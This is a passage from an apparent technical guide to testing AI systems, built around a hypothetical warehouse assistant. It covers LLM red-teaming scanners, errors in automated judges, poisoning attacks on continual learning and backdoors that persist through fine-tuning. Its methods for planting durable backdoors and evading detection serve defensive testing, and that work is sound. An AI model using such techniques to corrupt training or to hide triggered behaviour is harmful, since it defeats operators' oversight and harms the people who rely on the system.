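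Later releases have not extended the tests to other kinds of system, as far as their documentation shows. The front page for AVISE describes a framework for systems "from Large Language Models to specialized Continual Learning systems", but the reference pages describe only three tests, all for language models: Red Queen, a prompt injection test, and a check that a model can follow a conversation. Version 0.2.7, published in November 2026, includes ready-made connections only to language models. The helper is switched off in its sample configuration, so users have to turn it on to repeat the stronger version of the experiment.

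### What the judge got wrong

Comparing the judge with the researchers sorts every case into one of four groups.

| | Real failure, flagged | Real failure, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With helper | 101 | 7 | 12 | 105 |
| Without helper | 16 | 3 | 44 | 162 |

The judge got worse without the helper, by more than its accuracy alone suggests. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the judge got right, fell from 92% to 79%. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real failures, fell from 89% to 27%, so nearly three in four alarms were false. Recall, the share of real failures that the judge flagged, fell from 94% to 84%.

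Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when real failures are rare. A judge that passed every answer would find no failures, yet it would have been right in 206 of the 225 cases without the helper, or 92%. The real judge achieved the same accuracy with the helper.

Part of the decline in precision came from the judge. Lempinen and colleagues had written its instructions for conversations that followed the plan, but without the helper many conversations departed from it. Some answers were also hard for anyone to classify, because advice on how to spot a crime can include details that would help someone commit it.

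But precision would have dropped even if the judge had performed just as well as before. Let π be the share of cases that are real failures, r the judge's recall, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the helper, π was 48%, r was 94% and f was 10%. Without it, π was only 8%. Even if r and f had stayed the same, precision would have dropped to about 46%, because there were many more harmless answers to flag by mistake. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the same judge would have a precision of about 8%. So a judge that was good enough for earlier models may produce mostly false alarms on safer ones.

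A tester who knows r and f can correct the overall rate. If the judge flags a share q of the cases, the estimated share of real failures is

π ≈ (q − f) / (r − f)

With the helper, the judge flagged 10 of 25 cases (40%) for each of Mistral 3.2 and Nemotron 3 Nano, and the correction lowers both rates to 36%. The researchers found 44% for Mistral and 24% for Nemotron. The corrected rate is close to the average of those two figures, but it doesn't show the difference between the models, because the judge missed failures by Mistral and raised false alarms about Nemotron. Measuring a judge's errors separately on each model being compared is therefore safer.

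That means reading the flagged answers and a fairly large sample of the passed ones. Reading only the flagged answers would have missed 3 of the 19 real failures without the helper. If testers read 50 of the 165 answers that the judge passed and found nothing wrong, the interval described below would still allow a miss rate of about 7%, or 12 missed failures.

People make mistakes as well. Lempinen and colleagues treat their own reading of the answers as correct, and they don't report how often two readers agreed. When answers are as ambiguous as some of these, two people should label the same sample independently.

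### How much 25 cases can show

Even with a perfect judge, chance affects the measured failure rate. If a model would fail 10% of the time in the long run, 25 attempts might easily produce no failures, or as many as five. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of long-run rates that fit the observed result reasonably well.

Many people learn to calculate it as p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed failure rate and n the number of runs. This goes badly wrong with few failures. For 2 failures in 25 runs, it gives a range from −3% to 19%, and for no failures it gives exactly zero, as if 25 successes proved that the model never fails. Lempinen and colleagues use the Wilson interval instead:

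( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 failures in 25 runs, p is 0.08 and z²/n is about 0.154. The middle of the interval is (0.08 + 0.077) / 1.154, or 13.6%, and it extends 11.4 percentage points to either side. The range is therefore about 2% to 25%. This was the judge's result for Qwen 3.5, the model with the lowest reported rate, and it is consistent with anything from a very resistant model to one that gives in a quarter of the time.

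With no failures, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 25 runs, the upper end is 3.84/28.84, or about 13%. AVISE's generated reports recommend at least 100 runs, which would lower the upper end to 3.7%. To get it below 1%, a tester would need 381 runs without a failure.

These ranges are too wide to rank the best models. The judge flagged two cases for Qwen 3.5 and three for Nemotron 3 Super, while the researchers counted three for Qwen and two for Nemotron. That reverses the order, but a difference of one case in 25 means little.

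The interval accounts for sampling error but not for the judge's mistakes. For Nemotron 3 Nano without the helper, the judge flagged 13 of the 25 conversations, which gives an interval of 33% to 70%. The researchers found only two real failures, a rate of 8%, far below that interval. More runs with the same judge would have produced a narrower interval around the wrong number. The formula also assumes a random sample, but the researchers chose the 25 conversations by hand, and many share an activity or a cover story. The result may not hold for the other 535 conversations, let alone for attacks that a real opponent would invent.

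Repeating a prompt helps less than adding a new one. NVIDIA's scanner collects five answers per prompt by default, so 100 prompts produce 500 answers. If a prompt that works once usually works again, those 500 answers contain much less information than 500 different prompts would. A common approximation for the effective number is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of answers, m the number per prompt, and ρ the correlation between answers to the same prompt. With ρ at 0.8, the 500 answers are worth about 119 independent ones. Testers should still repeat prompts, because that shows whether a fault is reliable, but they should use the smaller number when they calculate the interval.

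AVISE can repeat runs, but in their own experiment Lempinen and colleagues ran each conversation only once with the helper and once without. They also had to allow the Qwen models ten times as much text as the others, because Qwen 3.5 was using up its limit on reasoning before it reached an answer. A scanner could easily record such a cut-off reply as safe, so testers should count unfinished answers separately.

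### Changing only the judge

In the AVISE experiment, the helper changed both the attacks and the answers given to the judge. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, isolated the judge's effect by giving several judges the same answers. They ran 25 of garak's attack categories three times each on Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5 mini, and collected about 23,000 answers. They compared the verdicts of garak's default judges, most of which apply fixed rules such as searching for a phrase, with those of the language model Grok 4.1.

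Garak's default judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the answers without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's default judges matched its labels 72% of the time, and Grok matched them 89% of the time. The researchers estimate that the choice of judge can raise or lower a reported success rate by up to 33 percentage points.

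| Attack category | Fixed rules | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Writing malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Repeating memorized text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Reproducing known spam and virus test strings | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The figures show how often each judge agreed with GPT-5.2. Fixed rules did well where success means producing an exact piece of text, which a search can find reliably. They did very badly where judging success requires understanding the answer. Neither judge did well on controversial topics, perhaps because it isn't clear what counts as a successful attack there. If so, the test needs a clearer definition of success before it needs a better judge.

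Switching only the few categories with the worst judges to Grok raised overall agreement from 72% to 81.9% and added just $0.15 to the cost of a scan. Agreement peaked at 89.9% with 17 categories switched, then fell slightly as more were switched, because some of the remaining rules were better than Grok. A majority vote among Grok and two other models did no better than Grok alone (88.1% against 89.3%).

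"Accuracy" here means agreement with GPT-5.2, another language model, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. Erez and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 against a human reader, the paper's first author, on 200 answers, and the two agreed on 93%. That is reassuring, but 200 answers is a small sample for 25 categories.

The study used version 0.13.2 of garak, and the developers have since started to publish measurements of their own judges. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* explains that they test these on labelled answers and rank them by F1, a combined score for precision and recall:

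F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score above 0.8 is labeled "excellent" and one between 0.4 and 0.6 "moderate". The AVISE judge scored 0.41 without the helper, so it would count as moderate even though 73% of its alarms were false. A tester should therefore look up precision and recall separately. Some of garak's judges have no scores yet.

Garak can also use z-scores to compare a system's pass rate with those of a set of reference models. This relative score cancels out much of the judge's error if the judge is equally strict with every model, but the AVISE results for Mistral and Nemotron suggest that judges are not always so consistent.

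### Why pictures and sound are harder to judge

Both experiments measured accuracy on text. With other modalities, a model may misread or mishear the request, and an automatic judge can wrongly score its confused response as a success.

Garak's audio probe is exposed to this problem. By default, its judge counts an answer as a successful attack if it finds no signs of refusal. Chen, Yu and colleagues' experiments on speech showed that a model can leave out the usual refusal phrases without giving much harmful help, so this kind of judge could greatly exaggerate the success of spoken attacks.

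For its FigStep probe, garak searches the model's answer for particular strings that should have come from the picture. This test is stricter because a confused answer is unlikely to contain them. But it could miss a model that complied in different words, and it might fail a model that only read out the picture's text before refusing.

A similar confusion arises in measuring attacks that make invisible changes to a picture. Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that the reported success rates of 60–80% mix cases where the altered picture changes the model's answer in some way with cases where the answer contains what the attacker wanted. If a doctored label makes the warehouse assistant describe a crushed carton as a bicycle, the attack has changed the answer, but the supplier still hasn't got the goods accepted. A test report should give both rates, since the first matters to someone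 who wants to disrupt the system and the second to someone who wants to control it.

A judge may also need to see the picture. In the earlier cleaning-products example, a judge that read only the typed question and the model's list of quantities could not tell that the mixture was dangerous. Giving the judge the photograph solves this but creates another risk, because the judge is then a multimodal model too, and an image that fools the target may also fool the judge. Testers usually know what they put in the picture, so they can give the judge a written description instead. For speech, they can supply the original script, so that transcription errors don't add to the judge's own mistakes.

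Tests that need little interpretation are better still. OWASP advises pairing each attack with its own detection method and, when an attack is meant to trigger an action, checking what the system did. If a hidden instruction tells an agent to email a file, the mail server's log is better evidence than the agent's answer. The warehouse's rule that "accept" is always wrong for a crushed carton needs no interpretation either. But the testers should also include some undamaged cartons, because an assistant that sends everything back would pass every attack test.

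## Testing whether poisoned data can corrupt an update

A scanner tests the current model, but the warehouse replaces that model every Sunday night. To find out whether someone could corrupt the new model through its training data, testers have to run updates on data they have tampered with. Research on poisoning shows what these tests should measure.

### Why learning in sequence helps the attacker

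In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with learning in sequence. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and blurred every training picture of one kind. In some runs the model learned all ten kinds together; in others it learned them over five tasks of two kinds each, with the blurred kind in the third task. The table gives the final accuracy on clean test pictures.

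| Training | Categories from tasks 1–2 | Categories from task 3 | Categories from tasks 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, clean | 93.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% |
| Together, one category blurred | 93.8% | 46.2% | 92.7% |
| In sequence, clean | 62.3% | 50.2% | 63.9% |
| In sequence, one category blurred | 43.8% | 41.9% | 50.2% |

The damage stayed within the third task when the model learned all the tasks together, but spread to earlier and later tasks when it learned them in sequence. This is probably because the model saw only two categories during the third task, one blurred and one sharp, and could tell them apart by the blur alone. Its weights shifted to use that shortcut, with no pictures of other categories to correct them.

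Learning in sequence also gives an attacker a new chance to poison the data with every update. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2026 paper, describes this opportunity for persistent manipulation as a vulnerability unique to continual learning. Each attempt can also have more influence. If the warehouse has 100,000 old cases and adds 500 a week, fifty tampered cases in one weekly update are about 0.05% of all its cases but 10% of the new ones.

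The operator may have no old data with which to test an update. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) point out that regularization methods often work without old data, for privacy or storage reasons, so nobody can track how well the model still performs old tasks. Their attack damages one old task of the attacker's choice. Tests of the new task can also mislead. Developers usually set aside part of the new data for testing, and if an attacker has blurred the whole batch, the test pictures are blurred too. In the tests by Pawlak and colleagues, accuracy on such data looked reasonable while accuracy on clean pictures was much lower. The warehouse therefore needs a fixed set of test photographs that never passes through the weekly pool.

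An innocent change in the data can look like an attack. If the phone used to photograph damaged goods has a dirty lens, all the pictures of crushed cartons will be blurred and the rest will be sharp. Software called a drift detector can detect that incoming data has changed, but not why. *Online AutoML* (2026), which tested poisoning on data from networks of connected devices, found that few of the detector's alarms coincided with poisoning, and warns against treating an alarm as proof. Attackers can also target the detector. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) found that attacks on malware classifiers work differently on the drift detectors that accompany them, so a tester has to attack both.

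### Making regularization fail

New data will still move the weights that elastic weight consolidation protects if its gradients are large enough to outweigh the penalty. Because the importance scores are approximate, an attacker can also look for data that moves the weights in directions where the penalty is small but the effect on old tasks is large. Once the model has learned something bad, the next round of importance scores will protect that too. *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners* (2020) traced the method's vulnerability to the way it carries information from task to task. Some early attacks did little damage. In one *PACOL* (2023) test on rotated handwritten digits, accuracy on the first task fell only from 63.2% to 59.7%.

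Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2023), in *BrainWash*, developed a much stronger attack. The attacker has the model's weights and the data for the next task, but no old data. The attack therefore uses the model to generate pictures that it recognizes as old categories, and these serve as substitutes. It then searches for changes δ to the new pictures that maximize

L_old(θ(δ)) − η L_new(θ(δ)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

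Here θ(δ) is the weights after training on the altered pictures, L_old is the loss on the substitutes, and L_new is the loss on clean pictures from the new task. If η is zero, the attacker cares only about making the model forget. A larger η puts more weight on preserving performance on the new task, so the operator is less likely to notice the attack. Finding θ(δ) exactly would require repeating the whole training run for every change the attacker considers, so the attack approximates it with a single training step.

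Abbasi and colleagues tested five regularization methods on three image collections. In one test, a model using elastic weight consolidation learned the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 in ten tasks. Learning a clean tenth task reduced accuracy on the earlier tasks by an average of 5.2 percentage points. When the attack altered every picture in the tenth task, which made up 10% of all the training data, the drop was 29.1 points. The version of the attack meant to escape notice caused a drop of 24.7 points.

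These figures are less alarming than they look because the attack could change each colour value by up to 30% of its full range, which people would often notice. Random noise of the same strength caused a loss of 12.2 points. The version meant to escape notice reduced accuracy on the new task from 68.3% to 42.2%, which an operator with clean test pictures would see at once. When changes were limited to 10% of the range, the earlier tasks lost 9.5 to 12.6 points under the attack.

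Pawlak and colleagues tested an attacker who can distort the data for one task, for example by blurring images, but has no access to the model or to any other task. They divided CIFAR-100 into one task of 50 categories and five tasks of ten, and trained the model using learning without forgetting (LwF), a regularization method that penalizes the new model for responding differently from the old one to the new data. Blurring the images in half the categories of the fourth task altered 5% of the training data and reduced final accuracy from 48.8% to 39.9%.

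LwF depends on clean new data, because the old model's outputs on blurred pictures poorly reflect what it had learned. That may explain why making the penalty ten times stronger more than doubled the damage to earlier tasks, although it reduced the damage to later ones by about 40%. A tester therefore can't assume that a stronger penalty makes an update safer.

Elastic weight consolidation lost much less accuracy in the same CIFAR-100 test, falling from 33.9% to 31.8%, but this is weak evidence that it resists poisoning. On CIFAR-10 it reached only 18.2% with clean data, where guessing would give 10%, so poisoning had little room to lower its accuracy.

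Single-task poisoning did far less damage when it altered 80% of the pictures in the chosen categories than when it altered all of them. A supplier that provides a tenth of the warehouse's cartons probably couldn't do much damage this way, but the only supplier of steel drums might.

### Corrupted and badly chosen replay

Replay can stop this attack from spreading. When Pawlak and colleagues gave the model a buffer of 2,000 clean pictures, blurring one CIFAR-10 category still harmed that category's task but changed accuracy on the other tasks by less than a percentage point. They caution that this protection is unrealistic, because their experiment let the attacker poison only one task, which guaranteed that everything already in the buffer was clean. In the warehouse, the buffer may already contain tampered cases from last month.

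Amnesia, the attack by Sharshar and colleagues, leaves the stored examples intact and controls which of them the system replays. It gives each category c a harm score u_c, usually a running average of the model's recent loss on that category. If the category's normal share of replay is p_c, the attack changes it to

p*_c = p_c exp(αu_c) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(αuⱼ)

When α is zero, each category keeps its normal share of replay. Raising α shifts replay towards categories with high scores, and the attack raises α until the mix reaches the limit an auditor would allow. The attack also favours high-loss examples within each category.

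The attack also worked on more advanced replay methods. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of ER-ACE, a method designed to limit disruption from new categories, from 65.2% to 34.2%. Earlier poisoning attacks that altered the data left lower accuracy in a comparison using basic replay (25.5% for BrainWash and 29.3% for Amnesia), but they were not subject to an audit limit.

It is unclear why Amnesia does so much damage. Each replay step used 50 examples. If these are spread evenly over ten categories, swapping one for an example from another category uses about 4% of the permitted change. But in 95% of the steps against ER-ACE, the attack used no more than about 1% of the permitted change. The mix of categories therefore hardly changed, so neglect of some categories can't easily explain why accuracy almost halved.

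The choice of examples within each category may matter more, but the other tests are inconclusive. A version that ignored the harm scores changed the mix much more but did less damage, leaving accuracy at 45.1%. A version that used the scores without the audit limit slightly improved accuracy, to 68.6%. For the warehouse, counting how often each category appears in the replay log is not enough. A better audit would record the random seed outside the sampler's control, repeat the draw and check that it selects the same examples.

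### Damaging what the model has yet to learn

Kluss and Bunzel attacked categories that a continual-learning model would learn later, whereas most earlier attacks were meant to cause forgetting. Their simplest attack gives the pictures in one update a label that belongs to a future update, for example labelling handwritten 2s as 9s before the real 9s arrive. On digits, this reduced accuracy on the later category by up to 62 percentage points, even though iCaRL, the method attacked, keeps a buffer of representative examples. On CIFAR-10, the largest loss was about 40 points, for a method that adds a new feature extractor (a part of the network that turns pictures into vectors) with every update.

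The attack relabels every picture in an update, so anyone who looked at a few of them would notice. It would also be hard to carry out through the warehouse assistant, because a worker can't confirm "water damage" before the company adds that category. The attacker would have to write to the database directly.

Kluss and Bunzel also used gradients to slightly alter pictures, on average fewer than half of the 5,000 in an update. When the altered pictures belonged to the category under attack, accuracy on that category usually fell to nearly zero. When the attacker altered the previous update instead, some later categories became somewhat harder to learn, many hardly changed, and one improved by more than 20%. The evidence that subtle changes can cause delayed harm is therefore much weaker than the evidence for mislabelling a whole update.

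They write that nobody had studied attacks on a continual learner's ability to learn new things, but Pawlak and colleagues had measured the effect of such attacks in the 2025 CIFAR-10 experiment above.

### Which attackers are realistic

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Who might have it in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| BrainWash | The current weights and all the new data for an update | An engineer, or an intruder with access to both |
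| Single-task poisoning | Nearly all the pictures in some categories of one update | The only supplier of a type of goods |
| Amnesia | Control of the replay sampler, plus stored labels and loss records | An engineer, or an intruder on the training server |
| Catastrophic Learning, wrong labels | Control of one update's data and knowledge of a future label | A database administrator |
| Catastrophic Learning, slight changes | Control of one update's data, another update's label, and the model and its learning method or a close imitation | An engineer, or an intruder with broad access |

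BrainWash and the gradient attacks need access to the live assistant's weights, which a supplier would not realistically have. A supplier could download the public model the company started from, but months of private updates would have changed the live assistant's weights. Someone inside the company might have this access, although an engineer who can replace the model file has easier ways to do harm. Amnesia is a more plausible attack for an insider because the sampler often runs as a separate service, so someone may control it without being able to change the model.

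### Comparing a clean update with a tampered one

The warehouse's testers first copy everything that affects an update, including the weights, replay buffer, training settings and random seed, and work only on the copies so that no tampered case reaches the live assistant. They update one copy with the week's clean cases and an identical copy with the same cases, some of which they have tampered with. To imitate a supplier, they alter the photographs but let the assistant and the worker choose the labels. To imitate a bribed worker, they also change the labels.

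The clean run is necessary because ordinary training can also damage a model. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two language models on three harmless tasks (writing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions) in all six possible orders. On average, the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral-7B and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama-3-8B. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. A tester who compared the models only before and after training could have mistaken the increase for poisoning.

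The warehouse's testers should also give both copies the same number of cases, in the same order, and the same number of training steps. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated some of the ordinary training with different batches and more training steps, those differences alone changed the average results by up to 3.3 percentage points.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

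| Test | Before update | After clean update | After tampered update | Effect of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old skill: crushed cartons recognized | 92% | 90% | 81% | −9 points |
| New skill: torn wrapping recognized | 10% | 84% | 79% | −5 points |
| Harmful requests refused | 95% | 88% | 87% | −1 point |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 2% | 2% | None |

The last column compares the two updated copies. The assistant's refusal rate for harmful requests fell eight points after the tampered update, but it would have fallen seven points without the tampering. Fixing the data therefore won't solve the company's safety problem.

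The testers should repeat both runs with several random seeds, because a one-point effect means little if clean runs differ from one another by two points. They should also report accuracy for each category. If the assistant recognizes 20 kinds of damage and its accuracy on one falls from 90% to 10%, the average falls by only four points.

Refusals of harmless requests also matter, and a test that covers only harmful requests would not detect an increase in them. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed examples of correct refusals and of helpful answers to harmless requests, Mistral's rate of answering harmful requests fell to 1.0%. But it then refused 66.4% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, up from 13.0% originally.

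A third copy can show how the assistant responds to a legitimate change, such as a week of photographs from a new phone. If that change affects the results as much as the tampering does, an alarm based on those results can't distinguish tampering from legitimate changes.

The testers should then give all the copies several more weeks of clean data, leaving any tampered cases in the replay buffer. One of these weeks should introduce a new category, water damage, to check for delayed harm to categories added after the tampering. Even a perfect result wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

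### Checking how far an update moved the model

The comparison shows whether an attack could work, but not whether someone has poisoned this week's data. To check for poisoning, Pawlak and colleagues propose saving the model before each update and measuring how much the update changes it. If the change looks suspicious, the system restores the saved version and skips that batch of data.

They call their measure a task vector, which normally means the difference between a model's weights before and after training. Their published algorithm measures the effect of that difference instead. It runs the new data through both versions of the model and compares the average activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes on. If a_l and b_l are layer l's average activations before and after the update, the distance for that layer is

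v_l = ‖b_l − a_l‖

The algorithm adds up these distances layer by layer and plots the running total. A steeper line means that the update moved the model further. With L layers, spaced one unit apart on the plot, the angle of the line is

β = arctan((v₂ + … + v_L) / (L − 1))

so the test amounts to checking the average distance from the second layer onwards. To set a threshold, the defender trains on a clean early task several times with different random seeds and calculates the angle each time. An update with a larger angle than the threshold counts as poisoned.

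Pawlak and colleagues say 92% of their evaluation tasks were clean, but their percentages match 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones. With the threshold that performed best overall, the method caught 17 of the 20 attacks when the attacker had blurred every category in a task and 14 of 20 when only half were blurred. It raised one false alarm among the 45 clean tasks, a rate that would give the warehouse about one a year. A more sensitive threshold caught 16 of the 20 half-blurred tasks but raised 9 false alarms, or about ten a year for the warehouse.

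These samples are small, so the detection rates are imprecise. For 14 detections in 20, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 48% to 85%. The method also needs at least one early task that is known to be clean, and in the experiments that task had the same number of categories as the tasks the method later checked. The warehouse's weekly batches are less uniform, and a new product line could change the model a lot even if the data is clean.

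The attackers in these experiments didn't try to avoid detection. Someone who knew about the check could look for damaging changes that barely move the activations, or spread the tampering over several weeks. Restoring the old model also means the assistant loses everything it would have learned that week. A supplier who could trigger the alarm repeatedly could prevent the assistant from learning at all.

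### From small image classifiers to large models

Researchers have tested most of these attacks on pictures of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, using networks that learned a few categories at a time. LLaVA-1.5 processes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels and starts with broad knowledge from earlier training, so the exact accuracy losses are unlikely to carry over. Sharshar and colleagues also tested two newer image networks, and Amnesia still reduced the better one's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 51.7% to 27.9%.

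In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence for chat assistants. They trained language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, then trained them on a new task with harmful examples mixed in. The table shows how often LLaMA2-7B gave harmful answers after learning to solve maths problems.

| Share of harmful training examples | Ordinary training | LwF | Dark experience replay |
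|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.0% | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 76.7% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 3.5% |
| 30% | 84.8% | 59.9% | 4.8% |

Dark experience replay stores old requests with the original model's raw output scores and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. It resisted the harmful examples well in this experiment, but the company doing the training controlled the stored examples, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an attacker gained access to them. The method also made the model refuse 14.4% of harmless requests in the test with 10% harmful examples, compared with 1.3% for ordinary training. LwF seemed just as safe until the share of harmful examples reached 20%, so the warehouse's testers should try several proportions of harmful examples before they call a method resistant.

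The experiment covered only one update after safety training, while the warehouse runs 52 a year. The researchers also did the safety training themselves, with 10,000 examples, so a commercial model with more thorough training might keep its refusals better.

A model's size alone doesn't protect it from poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The number of poisoned documents they needed stayed nearly constant, although the largest training set was about 43 times the size of the smallest. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. The percentage of poisoned data needed to backdoor a small model could therefore greatly overstate how much of a large dataset an attacker must control.

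That result concerns hidden behaviour, though, and an attacker who wants a large model to forget a whole skill may need far more data. Pawlak and colleagues had to alter nearly every picture in a category to seriously damage even a small model. Neither they nor Souly and colleagues tested a multimodal model, so the warehouse's testers will have to measure the safe number of tampered cases on their own assistant.

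## Testing for backdoors that survive later training

Suppose someone has tampered with the warehouse's training data so that the assistant accepts any carton with a small orange sticker on it. This backdoor may not affect the assistant's accuracy on clean test photographs, because none of them shows the sticker. The company might still hope that the weight updates every Sunday will remove the backdoor, since a model that can forget how to recognize crushed cartons might also forget its response to the sticker.

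Some evidence suggests that later training can weaken a backdoor without removing it. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three existing types of backdoor in an image classifier during the first of five tasks, then trained it on the other four using Learning without Forgetting (LwF). At first, the trigger patch determined the answer, and the model labelled a dog as a cat. After two or three more tasks, the dog's face influenced the answer more than the patch did, and the model labelled the dog correctly. Averaged over all five tasks, though, the three attacks still succeeded 73% to 75% of the time.

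### How preventing forgetting can preserve a backdoor

Methods that prevent forgetting may also preserve a backdoor. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, may assign high importance scores to the weights that respond to the trigger, and its penalty will then limit how much later training changes them.

A replay buffer may hold poisoned examples. If 500 of the 50,000 examples seen so far contain the trigger, a buffer that keeps 1,000 at random will hold about ten of them. With learned prompts, a backdoor in the downloaded model stays in the frozen network, which later training does not update.

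### Two attacks designed to last

Guo and colleagues then designed two attacks to survive later tasks. In the blind task backdoor, the attacker changes the part of the training code that calculates the loss, for example in a shared library, without having access to the company's data. While training runs, the code adds the trigger to a few examples, gives them the wrong label, and minimizes

L(clean examples) + λ L(triggered examples)

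while limiting how far the loss on earlier tasks can rise. Inspecting the stored data would reveal nothing, because the tampering happens only during training. But the company runs the same code for every task, so the attack can plant the backdoor again each time. Its persistence is therefore less surprising than that of the second attack.

To plant a latent task backdoor, an attacker needs to control the training of only one task. The attacker concentrates the backdoor in the neurons that matter most for that task, using the same kind of importance score as elastic weight consolidation. These neurons also tend to change little later, even when the learning method doesn't penalize changes to them. In a test with a replay method, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by 0.05 on average over later tasks, compared with 0.36 for 200 randomly chosen ones. This may be because different tasks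 mostly used different neurons, as Guo and colleagues found. When they put the backdoor in random neurons instead, it began to fail at the next task.

The latent attack was tested on six learning methods (four that use regularization or similar constraints and two that use replay), with three image datasets and two networks. In each of the 36 combinations, the attack added a small black square to 5% of the first task's images. It succeeded 89% to 91% of the time on average against both types of method, and at least 82% of the time in every combination. The change in average accuracy on clean images ranged from +0.6% to −5.2%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation between training runs.

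The trigger can also be a real object. With an orange ball in the photograph, the attack succeeded 86% of the time under LwF and 82% under a replay method that generates the old examples it replays. A supplier could as easily put an object or sticker on a carton, but planting the backdoor would still require control of one training task. In a text experiment, adding a baseball player's name to posts about hockey made the model classify them as baseball. The attack succeeded 93% of the time on average over ten tasks and 85% after the last task.

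Two defences did little to stop the latent attack. SentiNet looks for a region of a picture that produces the same answer when pasted onto other pictures. I-BAU looks for small changes that mislead the model, then trains the model to resist them. The attack's success rate was 90% without a defence, 89.5% with SentiNet and 88% with I-BAU. Guo and colleagues had adapted the attack to evade each defence, so the results don't show how the defences would perform against an attacker who didn't know about them.

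These experiments used small classifiers and at most ten tasks. When the researchers started the attack at different stages in the sequence, its success rate fell by less than two percentage points per task on average. This loss is small over ten tasks but could become large over the warehouse's 52 updates a year.

### Learned prompts and contrastive learning

Prompt-based methods suit companies that learn from several data suppliers but aren't allowed to keep the data. In *Attack on Prompt*, Nguyen, Tran and Ho (2025) warn that because these methods retain earlier learning well, they may also retain poisoned knowledge. In their attack, one supplier plants a backdoor that also works on other suppliers' data. The attacker uses a substitute dataset and influences which prompts the system selects, so that the trigger isn't tied to the attacker's own pictures. The attacker also simulates the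 victim model, both in its current state and as it continues learning, to find a trigger that will survive later training.

Searching for an effective trigger can instead produce an ordinary adversarial example, which causes a wrong answer without any poisoning. Nguyen and colleagues changed the training loss to avoid this. Testers also need to tell the two apart, which they can do by trying the trigger on a copy of the model trained only on clean data. If that copy also gives the wrong answer, the fault isn't a backdoor, and removing suspicious training examples won't fix it.

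Contrastive learning trains an encoder to give similar examples nearby vectors and different examples distant ones. CLIP was trained this way, and LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder. *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems* (Alfous and Kuniyilh, 2026) considers encoders that keep learning from cameras, meters and other connected devices. If an attacker gets the encoder to place triggered examples among the vectors for "normal", replay pulls them back there in each update. A second part of the loss, which preserves the old distances between vectors, also helps keep them there.

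If this is right, replacing the small classifier on top of the encoder won't remove the backdoor. Devices that each train a copy and send their changes to a central server could also spread it, because the server averages those changes. Alfous and Kuniyilh rate the persistence of backdoors in the encoder's vectors as "moderate" for ordinary continual learning and "high" for contrastive continual learning. These ratings come from reasoning about the loss, not from measured success rates, so they are better treated as predictions to test.

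### Language models after repeated fine-tuning

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, studied an attacker who plants a backdoor in a language model before publishing it and has no access to it afterwards. The trigger was a short string of tokens that made the model refuse to say whether a film review was positive or negative. To imitate an innocent user, the researchers then trained the model on clean film reviews, and afterwards on mathematics and programming. The table shows attack success rates for LLaMA3.2-1B.

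| How the attacker planted the backdoor | At release | After clean film reviews | After mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare tokens (BadNet) | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Trigger chosen for immediate success (BadNet-CE) | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| Direct edit of the weights (BadEdit) | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trigger chosen to persist (P-Trojan) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan, the researchers' own method, ended at 99% and 100% on two Qwen2.5 models. Further training nearly eliminated the simplest backdoor, so a tester who tried only that one would wrongly conclude that updates make the model safe. The paper measures persistence by dividing the final success rate by the initial one. The weight edit scores 100% on this measure even though it works only about half the time, so a test report should give both success rates.

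P-Trojan chooses a trigger for which the backdoor's gradient points in a similar direction to the gradient of the legitimate task. Training on the legitimate task then tends to strengthen the backdoor too. Cui and colleagues give a bound on the backdoor's loss L_b, which is small when the backdoor works well:

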